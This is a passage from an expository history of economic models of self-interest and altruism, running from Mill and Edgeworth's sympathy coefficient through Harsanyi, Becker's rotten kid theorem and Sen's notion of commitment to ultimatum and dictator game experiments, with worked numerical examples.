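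Mill limited the method in two ways. He applied it only to parts of life where wealth is people's main and acknowledged aim. There, treating the main aim as the only one comes closer to the truth than any equally simple assumption. He also allowed economists to correct for other motives only when they could show that those motives were at work in the particular case. Otherwise, an economist could excuse any failed prediction by inventing a motive.

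So Mill's economic man supports conditional conclusions about how people would act if nothing but wealth and its two drawbacks moved them. A prediction about actual landlords must also correct for their other motives. The comparison with astronomy also assumes that motives combine as forces do, each keeping its own effect whatever else is acting, as a planet's inertia does however hard the sun pulls. But a person's sense of duty might weaken if someone started paying her to do her duty.

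Mill thought economists had to reason from assumptions because they could seldom run experiments. Nobody can test a national policy in a laboratory, but experimenters can vary one motive at a time on a small scale, as they do when they compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game.

### Edgeworth's first principle

The Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth described the self-interested agent mathematically in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). "The first principle of Economics", he wrote, "is that every agent is actuated only by self-interest." Economists have often quoted this sentence, and Sen opened *Rational Fools* with it. They less often quote Edgeworth's suggestion, a few lines earlier on the same page, that real people are probably neither pure egoists nor pure utilitarians, who count everyone's happiness equally. When real people compare another person's happiness with their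 own in a calm moment, he suggested, the other person's happiness "counts for a fraction".

Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, reads the first statement as a simplification, which would make the two compatible. He cites a note in which Edgeworth says he is offering descriptions rather than definitions. A similar note four pages later comments on the heading "Demonstrations", so this one probably comments on the heading "Definitions" and has little to do with self-interest in particular. The remark about fractions is much better evidence for Baccini's reading.

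Mill's simplified agent wants wealth, whereas Edgeworth's wants pleasure, which may come from leisure or music as well as from money. Edgeworth's first principle leaves out other people's pleasure.

### The contract curve

Edgeworth wanted to know when self-interest is enough to determine the terms of a bargain. In his example, Robinson Crusoe hires Friday, and they have to agree on how much Friday will work and how much Crusoe will pay him. They may change the terms only by consent, not by violence, so the model imposes something like Smith's rule of justice on the bargain, whatever the two men feel about each other.

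Suppose they have provisionally agreed on ten hours' work for ten loaves, but both would prefer eight hours for nine loaves. They will change the contract, and keep changing it until no further change suits them both. Edgeworth called the resulting contract a settlement, and the line that joins all the settlements the contract curve. Creedy (1979), in *Edgeworth's Contribution to the Theory of Exchange*, identifies the points on this curve with what economists now call Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which neither party can gain unless the other loses.

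To find the curve, let *P* be Crusoe's utility and Π Friday's, and let both depend on the pay *x* and the labour *y*. For each man, draw a line through all the contracts that he likes exactly as much as the present one. Edgeworth called this a line of indifference. If the two men's lines cross, there is a gap between them that contains contracts both would prefer. If the lines only touch, there is no gap, and the men stay where they are. The lines have the same slope at that point, which gives Edgeworth's equation:

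(d*P*/d*x*)(dΠ/d*y*) = (d*P*/d*y*)(dΠ/d*x*)

This means that an extra loaf is worth the same amount of labour to Crusoe as to Friday. But it is one equation with two unknowns, so it leaves a curve of possible contracts. At one end Friday gains nothing by working for Crusoe, and at the other Crusoe gains nothing by hiring him. Moving along the curve makes one man better off and the other worse off. A modeller who assumes only that both men are self-interested can predict that they will end up on the curve, but can't predict which contract they will choose.

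Competition narrows the range of possible contracts. If a second employer and a second worker join, identical to the first pair, and the employers are keeping nearly all the gain, one employer can hire both workers on slightly better terms and leave his rival with nobody. The same reasoning rules out contracts that give nearly everything to the workers. Edgeworth argued that the range shrinks as more people join on both sides, until only one contract remains when there are indefinitely many traders.

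He expected many bargains to fall short of this. Trade unions and cooperative associations reduce the number of people who bargain independently, and he saw the same deadlock between nations, classes and sexes. Something other than competition would have to settle such disputes. He thought justice was too vague, because nobody could say why one way of dividing a cooperative's earnings was more equitable than countless others. But he noticed that the contract with the greatest total utility lies on the contract curve, because any change that benefited both parties would raise the total.

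### The coefficient of effective sympathy

In a footnote to this discussion, Edgeworth supposed that the two parties care about each other, as people already do within families and might one day do in politics. The first party then maximises *P* + λΠ instead of *P*, and the second maximises Π + μ*P*. λ is the first party's "coefficient of effective sympathy", and μ is the second's. This is probably the earliest formula to express sympathy as a weight on another person's utility, and Gary Becker's altruist of the 1970s has much the same objective. Edgeworth thought his formula described people in their calm moments, not when they are rushing to gratify themselves.

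He claimed that the new contract curve is the old one "between narrower limits", and that it shrinks towards the point of greatest total utility as the coefficients rise. The new curve must lie on the old one because any change that raises both *P* and Π also raises both of the new sums. Two sympathetic people will therefore make every change two selfish people would agree to. They will also make some that selfish people would reject, because a sympathetic person who has nearly everything would rather give some away.

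Suppose that two people have to divide £100, and that each one's utility is the natural logarithm of what she gets. Each extra pound is then worth less than the last, and going from £10 to £20 adds as much utility as going from £40 to £80. A person who keeps *x* and has a sympathy weight of λ maximises

ln *x* + λ ln(100 − *x*)

At her preferred division, one more pound is worth λ times as much to her as to the other person. So 1/*x* = λ/(100 − *x*), which gives *x* = 100/(1 + λ).

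| Sympathy weight λ of both people | Amount each would most like to keep | Divisions they can still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | All of them |
| 0.25 | £80 | Those giving each between £20 and £80 |
| 0.5 | £66.70 | Those giving each between £33.30 and £66.70 |
| 1 | £50 | None; both want the equal split |

If both have a sympathy weight λ of 0.5 and one of them holds £75, both want her to hand some over. At £66.70 she no longer wants to give, though the other would still like more. Their sympathy limits the disagreement to the middle third of the possible divisions.

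These figures depend heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If every pound added the same amount of utility, anyone with a λ below 1 would keep all the money. If utility were the square root of the amount, a person would keep 100/(1 + λ²), so someone with a λ of 0.5 would keep £80, the same as someone with a λ of 0.25 under the logarithm. An experimenter who sees a dictator keep £80 therefore cannot work out the dictator's sympathy weight without assuming how the dictator's utility rises with money.

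The equal split at λ = 1 also depends on both people getting the same utility from the same sum. If one of them gets twice as much utility from any amount, total utility is greatest when she has £66.70. Edgeworth readily accepted such conclusions. He thought that pleasures could be measured in the smallest increments a person can notice, and that some people had a greater capacity for pleasure and should generally receive more. Baccini shows that he extended this reasoning to races, sexes and classes, and argues that it made existing hierarchies look scientific. Using λ doesn't require sharing those views, but it does require a way to compare different people's utilities, and whoever chooses that method partly decides who gets what.

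When the parties can walk away, a little sympathy can widen the range of terms they might agree on, although a lot of it narrows the range. Edgeworth placed the ends of the curve where one party gains nothing from the contract, and said that sympathy would move both ends inwards. But a sympathetic person accepts some terms that a selfish one would refuse, because she also counts what the other person gains. Suppose two people are dividing £100, and each gets £20 if they fail to agree. If both are selfish, they could settle on any division that gives each between £20 and £80. If both have a λ of 0.1, each will accept as little as about £17, so the range is slightly wider. At a λ of 0.5 each would accept even less, but neither wants more than £66.70, so the range is narrower, as Edgeworth said.

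Edgeworth thought that even selfish parties had some reason to choose the contract with the greatest total utility. If they are deadlocked, each may think the possible settlements about equally likely, and both may prefer a guaranteed outcome to a gamble. In the example, if every division of the £100 is equally likely, the gamble is worth about as much to each person as a guaranteed £36.80, so both would rather have £50. But a tough negotiator who expects to get £70 by holding out has no reason to accept £50. Baccini also points out that self-interested people will not agree to maximise total utility if doing so leaves one of them worse off than she would be with no contract.

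### Sidgwick's two principles

Edgeworth offered his "fraction" as an addition to the scheme of Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who had found he could not refute rational egoism. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874; seventh edition 1907), Sidgwick compared three ways of deciding what one ought to do: following the moral rules that seem evident on reflection, pursuing one's own happiness, and pursuing everyone's happiness. According to Skorupski's *Three Methods and a Dualism*, Sidgwick held that only the two pursuits of happiness were grounded in practical reason, and concluded that the conflict between them was irreducible. He called this conflict the dualism of the practical reason.

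Each principle seemed reasonable to Sidgwick when taken alone. I have a special reason to care about my own happiness because I am the one living my life. Seen impartially, though, my happiness is no more important than anyone else's. The same act often satisfies both principles, since honest and helpful people tend to do well. But when doing my duty would leave me worse off in the long run, no act satisfies both, and Sidgwick found no higher principle to decide between them.

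Butler had trusted God to make virtue and happiness coincide. Sidgwick saw that this would remove the conflict between duty and self-interest, but he did not think he could establish it by argument. Harrison, in *The sanctions of utilitarianism*, describes the end of the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* as Sidgwick's confession that the whole work had failed. Sidgwick also spent much of his life investigating psychic phenomena, and *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* closely connects that research with this conflict. Evidence that people survive death would at least have left open the possibility that they are rewarded afterward for doing their duty.

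Edgeworth's fraction does not resolve this conflict. In the example, a person should keep £100 under egoism and £50 under utilitarianism. If her sympathy weight is 0.5, she keeps £66.70, which is wrong under both principles. The weight may accurately describe her motives and predict what she will do, but it gives her no reason to think she is doing right. Someone who has to choose an agent's objective, rather than just predict its behaviour, needs such a reason, and on Sidgwick's view only the weights 0 and 1 have one. Someone unable to choose between the two principles could defend a weight in between as a compromise, but that would be a third principle and would need its own argument.

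Edgeworth also saw that a person's conduct may not reveal which principle she holds. He wrote that a pure utilitarian might think it most beneficent to set aside her benevolence towards her competitors. She would then bargain exactly as an egoist does, while still caring about everyone equally.

### Wicksteed's non-tuism

The English economist Philip Wicksteed, in *The Commonsense of Political Economy* (1910), based his account of trade on the idea that people can trade for unselfish reasons. Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on "non-tuism" in economic relations (1910)* reproduces a passage in which he denies that there is any "taint or presumption of selfishness" in two people helping each other because each has purposes of her own. In his view, their relation is economic because of what he called non-tuism, from the Latin *tu*, "you". I may trade with you for the sake of my children, my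 church or the poor, and our relation is still economic as long as I am not acting for your sake.

A woman selling her late brother's house on behalf of his children might haggle over every pound, though she will gain nothing herself. She may care about the children as much as herself, so that her sympathy weight for them is 1, while her weight for the buyer is 0. Similarly, someone who plans to give her share of the £100 to a hospital, and doesn't care about the person she is dividing it with, will try to keep all of it, and anyone who saw only the division would think she was an egoist.

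Non-tuism therefore assumes much less about people than egoism does, but it makes the same prediction about how they bargain. It also fits Smith's butcher, who may be generous at home. A modeller who finds that traders drive hard bargains can conclude that they put little weight on the other party's interests in that transaction. She can't infer how they vote or what they do with the money afterwards, where the two assumptions may lead to different predictions. A heavy inheritance tax need not affect an egoist who intends to spend everything he earns, but it may change how much a man saves for his children.

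The assumption is weakest where people get to know the people they do business with. If a regular customer loses her job and a shopkeeper gives her extra time to pay because of it, the shopkeeper is acting partly for her sake, so the relation is no longer purely economic by Wicksteed's definition. The example doesn't contradict the definition, but the more shopkeepers behave this way, the less ordinary business the definition covers.

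Non-tuism also excludes spite towards the other party. A non-tuist would play the ultimatum and dictator games as *homo economicus* does, whether she wanted the money for herself or for a hospital. If responders refuse small offers to punish the proposer, or dictators give money away because they care about the recipient, then both egoism and non-tuism are false of them.

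## Altruism in the utility function and Sen's objection, 1955 to 1977

Economists did little with Edgeworth's sympathy weight for several decades. Gary Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974) reports that a few economists put other people into the utility function around 1900 but drew no conclusions from doing so. After the Second World War, John Harsanyi and Becker took up the idea. Harsanyi gave each person two sets of preferences, one for everyday life and one for moral judgement. Becker gave each person a single set that could include other people's consumption. Amartya Sen then argued that a single set cannot describe someone who acts on principle and leaves herself worse off.

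### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi (1977) distinguished personal preferences from moral ones with the example of a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid minor official. His preference may be reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. It would become one if he chose as though he had an equal chance of occupying every position in either society. He need not forget who he is, but he must do his best to disregard it. Harsanyi first published this model in 1953 and extended it in 1955.

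The model leads quickly to utilitarianism. If a society has *n* people with utilities *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, and the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, his expected utility is

(*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)/*n*

A rational chooser maximises expected utility, so he picks the society with the highest average utility. Suppose three people have utilities of 10, 10 and 10 in one society, and 25, 8 and 3 in another. He picks the second, because its average is 12 rather than 10. The philosopher John Rawls, who devised a very similar thought experiment, would have him pick the first, because its worst-off person has 10 rather than 3. Harsanyi thought Rawls's rule highly irrational, because it lets a tiny loss to the worst-off person outweigh any gain to everyone else.

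Harsanyi saw his chooser as a modern version of Smith's impartial spectator. The chooser is impartial because he has an equal chance of being in any position, and he sympathises by imagining how each position would feel to the person in it. But Smith's spectator also judges motives, while Harsanyi's chooser only compares results. The spectator condemns a runner who trips a rival, however much the runner would enjoy winning. To avoid approving of the tripping, Harsanyi applied the test to general rules instead of single acts. The chooser then asks whether people would be better off on average in a society where runners trip each other, and they presumably would not.

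Averaging, like Edgeworth's sympathy weight, requires a common scale for different people's welfare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent how people choose among gambles. Two people may enjoy £1,000 equally but differ in how much they would risk to get it. Critics have objected that adding up these utilities compares attitudes to risk rather than welfare.

Harsanyi's second argument does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. He proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank gambles consistently, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights need not be equal. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* explains that counting everyone equally requires a further assumption.

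Harsanyi thought that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish but favour themselves, their family and their friends over strangers. For example, a woman might give strangers a sympathy weight of 0.01 in her personal preferences and 1 in her moral ones. Harsanyi allowed that her moral preferences might have little influence on what she does from day to day. This describes Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and duty quite well but doesn't resolve it. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen regarded the two sets of preferences as an advance but complained that Harsanyi gave no way to choose between them when they conflict. Someone who wrote both sets into an agent's objective would still have to decide which one governs its choices.

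### Leaving malice out of the sum

If a thousand people would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a man take a beating, and he would lose 500, the beating would raise total utility by 500. Harsanyi rejected conclusions like this by excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the social sum. He argued that our obligations to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige me to help her hurt someone else out of spite. He still counted a malicious person's other preferences.

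This reason is attractive, but it doesn't follow from the equal-chance model. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people will almost certainly be a spectator, and the beating raises his expected utility by about 0.5. To forbid it, Harsanyi must tell him to ignore a pleasure he would really feel. Goodwill is therefore a separate moral premise, and it settles some of the moral questions that the model was supposed to settle.

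It is also hard to tell malice from a grievance. A worker who resents a colleague's higher pay may be envious, or she may object to being paid less for the same job. Whoever judges her motive also decides whether her resentment counts. Heath (1988) made a similar complaint about Harsanyi's screening of rash choices. He thought it made the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom.

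### Becker's altruist

Becker was more interested in predicting what altruists do than in defining morality. In his model of the family, the member he called the head cares enough about the others to give them money. Because the head can give money away, he in effect chooses how to divide the whole family's income.

Suppose a parent has 100, a child has 20, and the parent maximises

ln(own consumption) + 0.5 ln(child's consumption)

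The parent has a sympathy weight of 0.5, so he wants to consume twice as much as the child. Their total is 120, so he gives her 20, leaving himself with 80 and her with 40.

The parent's choice depends on the family's total income, not on who earned it. If the government takes 10 from him and gives it to the child, he cuts his gift from 20 to 10 and both consume as much as before. Becker used this reasoning to argue that government borrowing need not make the present generation richer at its children's expense, because parents who plan to leave bequests can leave larger ones. The parent's gifts also insure the child. If she loses 10 of her own income, the total falls to 110 and her consumption falls from 40 to 36.7, so she bears only a third of the loss.

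Becker applied the same model to charity, predicting that people's giving rises by a larger percentage than their income does and falls when recipients become richer. In the example, a 10% rise in the parent's income, from 100 to 110, raises his gift by about 17%, from 20 to 23.3. Becker cited estimates for 1962 in which a 1% rise in income went with a 1.3% to 3.1% rise in giving, depending on income class. He also cited a study of American giving between 1929 and 1966 that found that people gave less when recipients' incomes rose.

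These findings support the direction of Becker's predictions, but they are weak evidence about motives. Someone who gives out of duty and takes no pleasure in it would also give less to people who need less help.

### The rotten kid

Becker's best-known conclusion is that a selfish child will act in the family's interest if the head of the family is generous enough. He called this the "rotten kid theorem" and credited the name to the Barro family.

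Suppose the child could gain 10 by doing something that costs her parent 20. She would then have 30 and he would have 80, but he would divide the new total of 110 as before, leaving her with 36.7 instead of 40. She therefore refrains, though she cares nothing for her parent. She would also give up 10 of her own to raise his income by 20, since her third of the resulting 130 would be 43.3. An observer might easily conclude from these choices that she loved him.

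The result holds only if the parent decides on his gift after the child acts. If he had already committed to giving her 20, she would take the extra 10 and finish with 50. He must also know what everyone has, and want to give her more when the family has more.

This holds only if the parent would still give her money whatever she does. Suppose she could gain 60 by costing him 70, which would leave her with 80 and him with 30. He would want her to have only 36.7, but he couldn't take the rest from her, so she would do it.

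Finally, the child must care only about money, or care about other things in a very particular way. Suppose she earns 20 from a job, and quitting would give her free time she values at 10. If she quits, the family has 100. A parent who cares about her happiness counts the free time as part of her share and gives her only 26.7, so she is as well off as if she had 36.7 and no extra free time. She gets 40 if she works, so she keeps the job.

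But suppose free time lets her enjoy each pound 1.25 times as much. If she quits, the parent gives her a third of the 100, and she enjoys that 33.3 as much as she would enjoy 41.7 if she kept the job. So she quits, and the parent has 66.7 left instead of 80. Both would have preferred her to keep the job and receive 42.

Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed with examples that the theorem can fail in this way, and worked out when it holds. In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) gives the general condition, which is that each child's utility has the form

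*A*(*a*)*x* + *B*(*a*)

Here *x* is the child's spending and *a* is the list of everyone's actions. *B* can differ from person to person, but *A* must be the same for everyone who shares the money. Free time worth a fixed 10 changes only the child's *B*, so the theorem still holds. Free time that makes money more enjoyable to her alone gives her a different *A*, which violates the condition. Bergstrom also cites other economists' work in which the theorem fails for other reasons. One is that children can choose between spending now and later, and a child who expects to be rescued has less reason to save. Another is that the family faces an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to move.

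Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued in 1988 that altruism can make a family worse off, because an altruist cannot credibly threaten people she cares about. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, for example, a player with sympathy weight λ whose partner defects gets 5λ by cooperating and 1 + λ by defecting, so she prefers to cooperate if λ is above 1/4. A selfish partner who knows this can defect in every round and collect 5 each time. He would have to behave better towards an egoist, who would be willing to punish him.

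### Sympathy and commitment

Becker put concern for others into the utility function and assumed that people maximise it as usual. In *Rational Fools*, Sen accepted that this could describe one kind of concern, which he called sympathy, but argued that it left out another, which he called commitment.

Sen used "sympathy" for cases where another person's welfare affects your own. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen thought that acting on sympathy was in an important sense egoistic, because relieving other people's pain also relieves your own. Someone who only wanted to stop feeling sick could turn off the news, which would do nothing for someone who wanted to stop the torture.

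Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that you expect to leave you worse off than some available alternative. As Peacock (2019) explains in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Sen then widened the definition to cover acts that are best for you but that you would have chosen even if they were not. Suppose a nurse reports a fraud and her hospital promotes her for it. She acted from commitment if she would have reported it even if she had expected to lose her job for it.

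Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Economists often infer that people are better off with whatever they choose. If the nurse reports the fraud and loses her job, that inference implies that she is better off unemployed, even though she may have reported it simply because she thought she ought to.

Sen illustrated the distinction with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this was unfair, the second asks which apple the first would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the apple he got.

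If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, the other boy's enjoyment of the large one should make up for losing it. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple because he thought it was the decent thing to do. But he may also have offered the choice expecting the other boy to politely leave him the large one. Peacock reports that the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan doubted whether the example showed commitment, and describes the first boy as someone who follows a norm. Brennan's doubt seems reasonable, because the boy could be angry at the other's bad manners and still have wanted the large apple.

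Sen's better examples came from ordinary life. In one, a stranger asks the way to the station in a town of purely self-interested people. A local points him to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and check for anything worth stealing. Sen thought commitment mattered less for many kinds of shopping than for telling the truth, paying for public goods or working hard when nobody is watching, but he did not measure how common commitment was. He admitted that choices alone could not settle the matter and that economists would also need introspection and discussion, which many of them distrusted.

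### Ranking one's own rankings

Economists commonly use one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, what she thinks should happen and what she chooses. Sen argued that someone who made no distinction between these would be "a bit of a fool", even if her choices were consistent.

Sen proposed that people also rank their preference rankings. A man who prefers lamb to lentils may wish he preferred lentils, and may choose them for that reason. He thought a morality could work the same way, comparing different ways of ranking actions as better or worse rather than only identifying the best one.

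He applied this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players have the material payoffs used earlier, and neither cares how the other does. Each can act on the ranking that reflects her own payoff, or as if she ranked the outcomes differently.

| Ranking a player acts on | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | Result if both act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defect | Defect | 1 each |
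| Assurance | Cooperate | Defect | 3 each, if each expects the other to cooperate |
| Other-regarding | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 each |

A morality might put the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the players' own payoffs last. Someone who can't bring herself to cooperate with a cheat can then still act on the assurance ranking, which this morality places above pure self-interest. Each outcome still gives the players the same welfare as before, so each would still be better off with 5 than with 3. But if both act as if they had other-regarding preferences, each gets 3 instead of 1, which is better even by the selfish ranking.

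Adjusting a sympathy weight, λ, cannot produce the assurance ranking, in which a player prefers to cooperate if the other player does and to defect otherwise. Against a player who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ and defecting is worth 5, so λ must be above 2/3 for her to cooperate. Against a player who defects, λ must be below 1/4 for her to defect. No value of λ meets both conditions. With a λ of 0.5, she does the opposite of what assurance requires, defecting against cooperators and cooperating with defectors. Sympathy depends on how much each person gains, whereas the assurance ranking depends on what the other person does.

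A ranking of rankings can show which objective a person thinks she should have, but not which one she will act on when her objectives conflict. Sen's complaint about Harsanyi's two sets of preferences therefore applies to Sen's own proposal too, unless he adds an account of how people get from their moral rankings to their choices.

### Can one ranking include commitment?

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, divide Sen's argument into three claims: that commitment plays an important part in what people do, that the standard theory of rational choice cannot accommodate it, and that we therefore need a different theory of rationality. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Philip Pettit accept the first claim but reject the second.

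Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, argues that economists should keep one concept of preference and study the many things that shape it. He takes a preference to be an overall ranking, so a person's commitments help to form it, just as her tastes do.

Suppose, for example, that a player in the prisoner's dilemma subtracts 3 from her utility whenever she defects against someone who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator is now worth 2 to her, and cooperating with him is worth 3. Against a defector, she still gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. She therefore behaves as the assurance ranking requires by maximising a single utility function.

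So Hausman is right that one function can represent what a committed agent will pursue. But this function has to include how she treats other people as well as what everyone receives, and it no longer measures her welfare. The 3 she subtracts may not correspond to any unpleasant feeling. If a government used the function to estimate how well off she was, it would count her refusal to cheat as a benefit to her. Sen's objection still applies to anyone who wants the same function to represent what she will pursue and measure her welfare.

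An overall ranking also hides how much each motive contributed to it. This matters only if the agent's choices change. If an employer starts paying people for honesty, for example, a modeller needs to know how much of their honesty came from principle and how much from prudence. Hausman agrees that economists should study this, but they can't learn it from the ranking alone. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference like Hausman's. If so, anyone who writes a utility function should say what the numbers represent in that model.

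### Acting on someone else's goal

In 1985, Sen made the more radical claim that commitment could lead a person to act on goals that were not her own. In one of his later examples, a passenger in a window seat lowers the blind because his neighbour wants to play a computer game. The passenger would rather have the sunshine and thinks the game is a waste of time, but he doesn't think it is his business to stop his neighbour from playing.

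Pettit found it hard to see how anyone could intentionally act on a goal that was not his own. If the passenger lowers the blind on purpose, he must have some goal in doing so, even if only to let his neighbour do as he likes. Pettit thought people often change their goals to take account of others, but doubted they could set their own goals aside and still act for reasons.

Pettit's reply seems right about the passenger. Still, the passenger's goal is an odd one to write into a utility function, because he doesn't care about the blind's position for its own sake and would have left it up if the neighbour had wanted it up. A single function can represent him only if it refers to what the neighbour wants and to whose decision it is, not just to sunshine and computer games.

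Hans Bernhard Schmid defended Sen by arguing that people can act on a shared goal, one that belongs to a group and not to any one member. Two people moving a piano may each ask how they can get it upstairs together, and then do their own part. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair who asked what they should do together would choose mutual cooperation. Pettit could reply that each of them has made the group's goal her own. Even then, a modeller has to know which group each person thinks she belongs to before writing down what that person wants.

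### What Sen meant by sympathy

Peacock thinks commentators have concentrated on commitment and misread Sen's account of sympathy. Peter and Schmid, for example, describe people who help others and feel better for it, but do not say whether feeling better is the aim of helping or a side effect. According to Peacock, Sen's sympathy is first of all a feeling, and it need not lead to any action. A woman who hears that her brother has recovered from an illness feels better because he is better. She has made no choice, so it makes no sense to ask about her motive.

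Peacock argues that an action is based on sympathy in Sen's sense only if it benefits both someone else and the agent, and the agent would not have done it without expecting to benefit herself. Her goal is her own welfare, but she need not be trying to maximise it. An act that makes her better off, but not as well off as possible, therefore seems to fit Sen's first definition of commitment too. Peacock resolves this overlap by arguing that commitment depends on a person's reason for acting, not on how well off she expects to be, so a committed act may leave her better off, worse off or the same.

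On this reading, many people we would ordinarily call sympathetic do not act from sympathy in Sen's sense. Batson's high-empathy subjects, for instance, seem to have wanted to help the other person and not just to feel better. Sen allowed for this kind of altruism, in which another person's welfare is a separate concern, and Peacock classes it as commitment.

Given Peacock's distinctions, a term such as λ*v* in a utility function may mean that the agent feels better when another person does, that she helps in order to feel better, or that she wants the other person to be well off whether or not she feels anything. All three interpretations could predict the same gift, but they predict different behaviour if she can avoid feeling bad without helping.

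## Bargaining experiments and the idea of bounded self-interest, 1982 to 1999

In September 1977, the same year Sen published *Rational Fools*, Werner Güth had just become a professor of economics at the University of Cologne. The organisers of a workshop for game theorists and social psychologists offered him money to run experiments. Güth and Kocher (2013) recall in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that he got 1,000 German marks and began preparing a study of take-it-or-leave-it offers, which was the first experiment with the ultimatum game.

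### Offers and refusals

*Homo economicus* offers the smallest possible amount in this game and, as responder, accepts it. Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published very different results in 1982. Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics* summarises 21 of their games, in which each pair had a few marks to divide. The proposers offered 37% on average, and seven offered exactly half. A week later, experienced players offered 32% on average and only two offered half, but responders refused five of the 21 offers.

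After a week to think about it, people made slightly lower offers, and nearly a quarter of the responders still turned money down. If people had made generous offers only because they were confused, the offers should have fallen close to zero.

Twenty-one games is a small sample, but later experiments with more people and more money had much the same result. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), pooled 875 offers from seven countries. Proposers offered between 40% and 50% of the money in 71% of the games, and less than 20% in under 4% of them. In one Indonesian experiment the sum was worth about three months' income, and 57% of proposers still offered between 40% and 50%. Large enough sums would presumably change how people play. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler, in *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics* (1998), guessed that few people would turn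 down 5% of a million dollars.

Responders accept nearly all offers of 40% to 50% and very few offers well below 20%. Güth and Kocher point out that a proposer makes the most money by offering about 40% or half, given how often responders refuse. The refusals are therefore much better evidence against the self-interest assumption than the offers are.

People's idea of a fair split also depends on how they got their roles. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Hardly anyone then offered half, and offers clustered around a third, in proportion to what the two players had paid.

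The 1982 paper included a second, more complicated and less well-known game. One player sorted five black chips and nine white ones into two piles, and the other chose a pile. Every chip was worth 2 to the divider, but to the chooser a black chip was worth 2 and a white chip 1. A selfish divider separates the colours, and a selfish chooser takes the black pile because it is worth 10 to her and the white pile is worth 9. The divider then gets 18. If the chooser took the white pile instead, she would lose 1 and reduce the divider's payoff to 10.

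In *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*, van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014) report that the selfish prediction was much more accurate in the chip game than in the ultimatum game. Eric van Damme suggests that an unfair offer is obvious in the ultimatum game, whereas players of the chip game have to work out that an offer is unfair. If so, people who look selfish in a complicated contract may not have noticed that it is unfair.

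### Generosity without fear of refusal

In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game to see how much of an offer is due to fear of refusal. According to Fehr and Schmidt's figures, 82% of the 67 proposers in the ultimatum game offered between 40% and half of the money. In the dictator game, about 20% gave half, another 20% gave nothing, and 60% gave something in between. Fear of refusal therefore explains many of the even splits in the ultimatum game, but about four in five dictators still gave away money they could have kept.

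Dictators are also less predictable than proposers. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, found that ultimatum results hardly changed with the stakes or the players' nationality, while dictator results varied with many details of the design. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, about 40% of dictators gave half and another 40% gave nothing. In another experiment, which guaranteed anonymity, over 60% gave nothing.

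Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator Games*, pooled the results of more than a hundred papers. On average, dictators gave away 28% of the money. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. With logarithmic utility, as in the earlier example of dividing £100, a person who gives away 28% has a sympathy weight λ of about 0.39. But if every dictator had that weight, each would have given about 28%, whereas more than a third gave nothing.

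Most of the subjects in these experiments were students. In 2001 *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists, reported experiments in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The selfish prediction failed in some way in every society, and they differed far more from each other than groups of students do. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, who almost never refused an offer, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Among the Au and the Gnau of New Guinea, responders often refused offers of more than half the money. The researchers connected these refusals with a local custom that accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt.

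Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where they gained more by working with people outside their families. Within a society, age, sex and wealth explained little of the variation in offers. These results suggest that markets make people less selfish, although a correlation across fifteen groups cannot show that trade made anyone fairer. The differences between societies are a reason not to treat a number estimated from students in one country as a fact about human nature.

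### What customers call unfair

In telephone surveys of Canadian households, published in 1986, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described the conduct of a firm and asked whether it was fair. In one case, a hardware shop has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82% called this unfair, although economists expect a market to respond to a shortage with a higher price.

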